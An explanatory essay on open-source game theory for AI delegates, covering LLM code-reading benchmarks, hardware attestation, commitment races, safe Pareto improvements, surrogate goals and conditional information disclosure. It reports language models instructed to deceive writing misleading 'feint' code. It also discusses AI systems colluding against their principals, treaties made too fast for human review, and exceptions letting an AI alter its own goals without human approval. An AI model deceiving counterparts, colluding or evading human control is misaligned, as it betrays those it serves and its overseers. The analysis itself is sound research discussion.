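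Delegates could use language models to speed up the slow proof search in Critch and colleagues' programs. A model could suggest proofs to try, and a small checker would reject any invalid ones, so the agreement to cooperate would be safe even if nobody understood how the model worked. People would still have to specify precisely what the delegate must do, and defining a fair treaty is much harder than stating a mathematical theorem.

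### Language models in open-source games

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests how well language models can read and write strategic programs. Its reading test, SPARC, uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma from a public software library. The model sees a strategy's Python code and predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the programs to find the correct answers. They also tested versions of the code with meaningless strings in place of names, so that models couldn't rely on helpful names.

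| Model | Original code | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

All the models had instructions to work step by step except the reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Without those instructions, Mistral Small scored 40.2 per cent on the original code, worse than a coin flip. Models also did worse on strategies that make random choices. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

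A calculation with the money machines gives a sense of how accurate reading needs to be. Suppose AliceBot cooperates whenever it predicts that BobBot will, and its prediction is correct with probability a. If BobBot cooperates, Bob's expected payoff is

100a − 100(1 − a) = 200a − 100.

If BobBot defects, Bob's expected payoff is

200(1 − a).

Cooperating pays Bob better when the reader's accuracy, a, is above 3/4. At 88 per cent accuracy, he can expect $76 from cooperating and $24 from defecting, so Alice doesn't need a perfect reader to give him a good reason to cooperate.

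Bob chooses which program to submit, so he can look for one that AliceBot will misread. SPARC doesn't measure this, since its strategies come from a research library rather than from opponents trying to fool a language model. Predicting a program's moves against an unconditional cooperator is also easier than predicting its response to another program that is reading its code.

Human programmers take shortcuts too. In AXRP's episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament of open-source programs where many entrants cooperated if the other program contained a particular string meaning "I will cooperate with you". A program that defects can include the same string. Filan doubted that checking for the string made sense on reflection, though he thought simple tricks could be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation.

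Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, both players submitted a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code. Before writing the next program, each player could study its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The researchers ran ten matches for each pairing. They used the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point for taking a coin of its own colour, but loses two points when the other player takes a coin of that colour.

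Some players only had to maximize their score. Cooperative players also had to avoid deceiving or exploiting their opponent, while deceptive players could deceive where it helped. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting strategies. The cooperative players mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tactics. The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly used feints, code written mainly to mislead. Every type generally scored best against cooperative players, but the exploitation was moderate, and the deceptive players didn't substantially outperform their opponents.

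The feints are a problem for the safety argument because they show that access to source code also gives a dishonest programmer a way to deceive. A proof-based delegate would be harder to fool than one that relies on a language model's impression of the code.

The programs also used each other's code less as the matches went on. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, the players settled on simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat doesn't require access to source code. These results are therefore better evidence that language models can cooperate in repeated games than that they can cooperate in one-off games, as FairBot makes possible.

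Finally, the researchers simulated competition between the three types of player. If xᵢ is the share of type i in the population and A is the table of average payoffs, the share changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

The first term in the brackets is the type's average payoff and the second is the population's, so types with above-average payoffs spread. In the Coin Game, players that only maximized their score took over. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

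Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. A true program equilibrium has to withstand every program a player could submit, whereas the simulation compares one model under three sets of instructions. The experiments also had only two players at a time and no formal verification. In their conference slides, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that language models have the ingredients to make open-source game theory a viable approach to the safety of interacting AI systems. The experiments support this for reading and writing code, but not for the proofs that a handshake also needs.

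### Is the code on display the code that runs?

Alice could show Bob a fair program and run a different one. The theory of open-source games assumes this doesn't happen. In practice, each side has a motive to send false code. Each also has a reason to keep its real code private, since an opponent could search it for security flaws.

Hardware can solve part of the problem through attestation. A chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the software loaded on the machine, and signs it with a secret key that the rest of the machine can't read. Bob checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the code he examined. For a language model, the fingerprint must also cover the prompt, because the same weights can behave very differently with a different one.

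Matching fingerprints would be enough for Tennenholtz's original method, where a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. But if Bob doesn't understand the network, he can't predict what it will do from proof that it is running. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Even a perfect chip can only verify what runs on its own machine, so Alice could keep AliceBot's promises on one computer and break them with another.

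The parties could avoid showing each other their code by sending negotiating programs to a neutral computer that reveals only the final agreement. These programs needn't contain the AI systems they represent. Two AI systems could also build a third together, watch each other throughout construction, and then give the new system control of their resources. Either way, they still need a computer or construction process that both can trust.

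### Cooperation against the principals

If AI systems can make reliable agreements with each other, they can also use them to work against the people they are supposed to serve. Logical handshakes could make such collusion more dependable, because programs that can verify each other could rule out in advance the confessions that human conspirators have to worry about. Preventing handshakes wouldn't rule out collusion, though, since systems that can communicate may manage it without them.

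One reply, based on StrivingForLegibility's approach, is to make delegates legible to their principals as well as to each other. If AliceBot can take only actions that Alice has approved, it can't agree to do anything else. She can also require a record of each agreement, like the reports that ambulance crews write. The inspection rules for active shields would let everyone affected examine the design.

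Legibility between programs doesn't guarantee any of this. In StrivingForLegibility's three-player example, A and B coordinate while C, who could be a person, may be unable to tell. A list of approved actions may not help much either, if several harmless actions add up to a harmful plan. The principals would need to understand the agreements themselves, which takes time. *Counterfactual Mechanism Networks* describes hypothetical superintelligent systems that agree on disarmament within moments of suspecting each other's existence. People couldn't review such a treaty before it took effect, so they would have to decide beforehand which kinds of treaty to allow.

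## How does this work relate to the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk?

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that tries to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI, including conflict between AI systems. StrivingForLegibility works on some of the same problems and draws on some of the same researchers, but this overlap isn't evidence of affiliation with either organization or of influence in either direction. LessWrong's *Open Source Game Theory* page lists ten of StrivingForLegibility's posts and two from the Center. StrivingForLegibility also commented on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024), a post that drew on conversations with the Center's staff, and agreed there with a point made by Caspar Oesterheld. Oesterheld worked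 at the Center in 2016, and Critch and colleagues cite his simulation-based program.

### What the two organizations work on

In a 2023 AXRP interview, Oesterheld described the central problem of cooperative AI as one in which two companies or governments each build an AI system, and the systems then interact in a setting where they could gain by cooperating but could also come into conflict. Alice and Bob's programs are in this position. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that AI agents differ from the agents game theory has traditionally studied, and that this creates both opportunities and difficulties.

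The Foundation's 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorts possible failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to act together, like two drivers who want to avoid each other but swerve to the same side. In conflict, systems with different goals fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all. In collusion, systems cooperate at the expense of other people. The report also lists factors that make these failures more likely, one of which is commitment and trust. Systems miss out on agreements when they can't make believable promises, but the ability to make believable threats may cause new conflicts.

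Logical handshakes address miscoordination most directly, because they lead programs to the same joint policy. StrivingForLegibility's work on leverage and negotiation is about conflict, and the whole sequence is about commitments that others can verify. The sequence contributes less on collusion, which handshakes could make easier. Its examples mostly have two or three players, so they don't cover the report's concerns about large networks of AI systems.

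The Center on Long-Term Risk has a narrower purpose than the Foundation. Its *Research* page gives its goal as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI, and its staff are especially concerned with suffering on an astronomical scale. Its 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for technical and political ways to avoid conflict involving very powerful AI systems. One of its two current agendas studies how language models acquire character traits, which has little to do with StrivingForLegibility's proposals. The other, Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), is much closer to those proposals. It starts from the possibility that AI systems will be able to make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, as programs do in open-source games.

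DiGiovanni warns that this ability could also make conflict worse. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. In this commitment race, both might lock in their demands before either learns about the other's. Each system could promise to back down if the demands turn out to be incompatible, but if the other knows about that promise, it can exploit it by demanding more. Each may therefore prefer to commit unconditionally.

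Access to source code doesn't prevent this by itself. FairBot can respond to its opponent's program, but Alice and Bob have to choose their programs first. If Bob has already submitted one that never backs down, AliceBot will read it too late to stop him.

### What to do about a bully

Chicken is a simple example of this problem. With the payoffs used earlier, if only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 2. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver an average of 1.5.

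Suppose AliceBot reads BobBot's code and finds that it always goes straight. AliceBot gets 1 by swerving and nothing by going straight, so its best response is to swerve. But if Alice writes a program that always makes the best response, Bob's best choice is a program that always goes straight and makes this obvious. If Alice reasons the same way, she also submits a program that always goes straight, and they crash.

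StrivingForLegibility would have AliceBot first try a handshake on the coin toss. If that fails because BobBot has committed to going straight, AliceBot should treat the commitment as an unfair offer and sometimes refuse it. If it goes straight with probability q, Bob's expected payoff is

2(1 − q).

This is below 1.5 when q is above 1/4, so if AliceBot goes straight slightly more than a quarter of the time, Bob would have done better to agree to the coin toss. But this also lowers Alice's own expected payoff from 1 to just under 0.75.

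If a crash is worse, Alice can deter Bob with a smaller risk of one. Suppose a crash gives each driver a payoff of −10. Bob's expected payoff is then 2(1 − q) − 10q, which is below 1.5 when q is above 1/24, or about 4 per cent. But at that threshold Alice's expected payoff is only about 0.54, because she suffers from the crashes too. Accepting this risk benefits her only if Bob takes her policy into account when he writes his program.

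Soto asked why Alice should expect Bob to do so. Bob might have his own idea of fairness and punish programs whose idea is too different from his. For example, suppose he thinks he should go straight 80 per cent of the time, which would give him 1.8 on average and Alice 1.2. Alice can accept this or insist on an equal chance. If she insists, there is some probability p that BobBot will agree, giving her 1.5. Otherwise BobBot always goes straight and AliceBot carries out its threat, giving her about 0.75. Insisting pays better on average when

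1.5p + 0.75(1 − p) > 1.2,

which means that p must be above 0.6. Whether Alice should stand up for her idea of fairness therefore depends on what she believes about Bob before she has seen his program. Bob has to make a similar guess about her, and if both are too optimistic, both insist and both lose.

Soto's argument succeeds here. StrivingForLegibility is right that two programs built to deter bullies can form a program equilibrium. But the programs can also form one if Alice's always swerves and Bob's always goes straight. Alice can't get more than 1 against a program that always goes straight, and Bob already gets 2, the most the game offers. Showing that a good equilibrium exists doesn't settle which equilibrium the players will end up in, a question theorists call equilibrium selection. StrivingForLegibility's policy may still be a good convention to promote, because if most programmers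 deterred bullies, bullies would stop gaining from it. Soto also accepted that many practical improvements are possible, because people know something about how real agents tend to think.

### Can learning more make an agent worse off?

StrivingForLegibility thinks a well-designed program should never want to give anything up to remain ignorant, even in a commitment race. If AliceBot would swerve on learning that Bob had committed to going straight, Alice might prefer it never to find out. StrivingForLegibility considers this a design fault, because learning about Bob's commitment doesn't force AliceBot to swerve. AliceBot might even be a copy that Bob is simulating to find out how it would react to his commitment. If the copy refuses to give in, Bob may decide not to commit at all.

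In the same discussion, Yudkowsky defended a similar view of updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best from their initial beliefs. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450.

Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss, but an updateless agent still pays. Yudkowsky argued that such an agent can learn anything safely, because new information doesn't make it abandon a policy it wanted to keep. The exception would be if somebody accepted a loss in order to punish it for learning.

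Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn. The difficulty is deciding which of their actions should depend on what they learn. If AliceBot swerves whenever Bob has committed, it avoids crashes but Bob can exploit it. Ignoring his commitment prevents this exploitation but risks a crash. Alice has to choose between these policies, or some mixture, using beliefs that may be badly wrong.

StrivingForLegibility replied that an updateless program could include ordinary learning among its possible policies and use it wherever that looked better, so it should do at least as well as a program that always updates. This is true by the program's own initial estimates, but those may leave out whole kinds of situations, especially when other intelligent agents are involved. So StrivingForLegibility can defend the claim that information needn't hurt a well-designed agent, but Alice can't tell from that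 claim which design will do well against Bob.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to be clever enough to solve this. Soto doubts it and compares bargaining to the board game Go, where a more intelligent player finds it easier to beat a human but not a copy of itself. Likewise, smarter negotiators can find better ways to agree, but also better ways to get slightly more than their share. Soto thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same approach and easily coordinate, for example through logical handshakes. No theorem supports either prediction. Soto suggested that people could still help early AI systems avoid naive commitments by teaching them about ideas such as safe Pareto improvements.

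### Making disagreement less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how delegates are instructed that leaves every principal at least as well off as the original instructions would, however the original game would have been played. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2021, building on an idea that Oesterheld had proposed while at the Center. In DiGiovanni's more general version, p stands for the programs the parties would originally have used and f for the change. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if

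uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)

for every party i and every p in the set under consideration, where uᵢ is that party's payoff.

For example, suppose AliceBot and BobBot each demand a share of $100. If their demands add up to $100 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise they fight. Each is equally likely to win the whole $100, but fighting costs each side $30, so each ends up with an average of $20. Alice and Bob could instead tell their programs to make the same demands, but to simulate the fight if they can't agree. The loser of the simulation hands over the money, and nobody pays for a real fight.

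| Alice's demand | Bob's demand | Average payoffs with a real fight | Average payoffs with a simulated fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | Alice $60, Bob $40 | Alice $60, Bob $40 |
| $40 | $60 | Alice $40, Bob $60 | Alice $40, Bob $60 |
| $60 | $60 | Alice $20, Bob $20 | Alice $50, Bob $50 |

With a safe Pareto improvement, Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a fair division. Both may still believe that they deserve $60, and a program that would have conceded still concedes. The change only affects what happens when they fail to agree. StrivingForLegibility's counterfactual mechanism networks also try to improve the outcome of failed talks before settling the rest, but the parties still have to find each step fair, and a safe Pareto improvement avoids much of that dispute.

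It doesn't always prevent a real conflict. DiGiovanni gives an example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share and the other demands 80 per cent, threatening to set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that if negotiations fail, both will attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices. They would still fight, but both would prefer this to the original outcome.

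Another method is to give a delegate a surrogate goal. Suppose Bob might threaten to burn down Alice's warehouse. Alice can design AliceBot to also care about a worthless computer file, and to give in to threats against the file as often as to threats against the warehouse. If deleting the file is slightly easier for Bob than burning the warehouse, he will threaten the file. He is as likely as before to get what he wants, but if AliceBot refuses, Alice loses nothing of value.

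### Would each side agree?

An improvement that benefits both sides when their demands stay the same may tempt them to demand more. In the $100 example, suppose Alice expects Bob to demand $60. If the fight would be real, she does better by asking for $40 than by fighting for an average of $20. If it would be simulated, she can demand $60 and get $50 on average. Bob's payoff then falls from $60 to $50, so he would have been better off refusing the simulation.

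Bob can protect himself by agreeing only if AliceBot makes the same demand whether or not BobBot takes part. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence. A program's source code could show that it meets this condition, so legibility would be useful here too. But Alice might have written AliceBot to demand more because she expected Bob to take part. For example, AliceBot could demand $60 whatever BobBot does, although Alice would have chosen $50 if she had known that Bob would refuse. Some researchers want to rule this out as well, but DiGiovanni leaves open whether that is necessary. Reading AliceBot's code wouldn't reveal what Alice would have written if she had expected Bob to refuse.

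Surrogate goals have a similar timing problem. If Alice adopts one first and then lets AliceBot decide how hard to bargain, AliceBot has a reason to take threats against the file seriously. But if Alice sets the demands herself, she can be reckless because she knows Bob will only threaten a worthless file.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarizes a more general result by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé. They studied programs that renegotiate after failing to agree, provided the other program will too. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to submit such a program. Each also prefers to accept renegotiated outcomes that guarantee everyone at least their worst payoff from any efficient agreement. An agreement is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else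 doing worse. In Chicken, one driver swerves in each efficient outcome, so each driver gets at least 1, compared with 0 if they crash.

The guarantee is less useful for dividing $100, since giving all the money to the other side is also efficient. The worst efficient payoff is therefore $0, less than the $20 average from fighting in the example above. If a war would cost each side thousands of dollars, a guarantee of $0 would be worth much more. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee the players anything better than their worst efficient payoff.

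The assumptions raise part of the dispute between StrivingForLegibility and Soto again. One is that Alice doesn't expect Bob to bargain harder just because she is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's justification is that if Alice offers the fallback only to programs that don't bargain harder in response, Bob would lose it by bargaining harder. But Bob might refuse the fallback anyway, or treat Alice's interest in it as a sign of weakness. So whether Alice should take part still depends on her beliefs about Bob, though she needs to assume less about him than in Chicken, where she had to guess whether he would accept her whole standard of fairness.

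The results also require each program to verify what the other would have done against a different program. This logical line-of-sight is hard to obtain when the delegates are neural networks. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might need less of it. If Alice handed the whole negotiation to a delegate with a surrogate goal, Bob might only have to verify that she had changed its goals. Even then, the parties may prefer different improvements and have to bargain over which to use. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé reduce this problem by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes.

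DiGiovanni also worries that people or early AI systems could rule out these options by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult people. The exception would weaken the kind of human control that StrivingForLegibility wants for delegates, and a system might wrongly conclude that it applied. Developers could avoid some of that risk by approving specific surrogate goals in advance.

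The Center plans to test whether language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. The Center can begin this work with AI systems that people already use, whereas StrivingForLegibility's handshakes need delegates that other programs can verify.

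### Revealing secrets on conditions

Two programs can read each other's code and still fail to agree because their principals know different things. Suppose Alice and Bob dispute $100 and a fight would cost each of them $20. There is a 30 per cent chance that Alice is strong and would win 80 per cent of fights. Otherwise she is weak and would win 40 per cent. Only Alice knows whether she is strong. A strong Alice expects $60 from fighting and a weak Alice expects $20. Bob does best by offering slightly more than $20, which earns him nearly $56 on average, compared with $40 if he offers enough to satisfy a strong Alice. A strong Alice rejects the low offer, so they fight 30 per cent of the time.

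A strong Alice could show Bob her defences to prove her strength. But suppose this would also reveal weak points that reduce her chance of winning to 50 per cent. She would then expect only $30 from a fight, and Bob could offer her little more than that. So she does better to keep her defences secret and fight.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton studied programs that disclose private information only if the other program makes a suitable commitment. In this example, AliceBot could reveal her defences after verifying that BobBot would give a strong Alice $70 and not exploit her weak points. Alice would get $10 more than by fighting, and Bob would keep $30 instead of an expected $0. DiGiovanni and Clifton found cases where full cooperation is possible with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure.

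This means a legible delegate doesn't have to publish everything its principal knows. Alice can keep her defences secret from anyone who hasn't agreed to her conditions, which removes one reason not to use such a delegate. But AliceBot still has to verify BobBot's commitment before it discloses anything, and BobBot needs a way to check that the information it receives is true.
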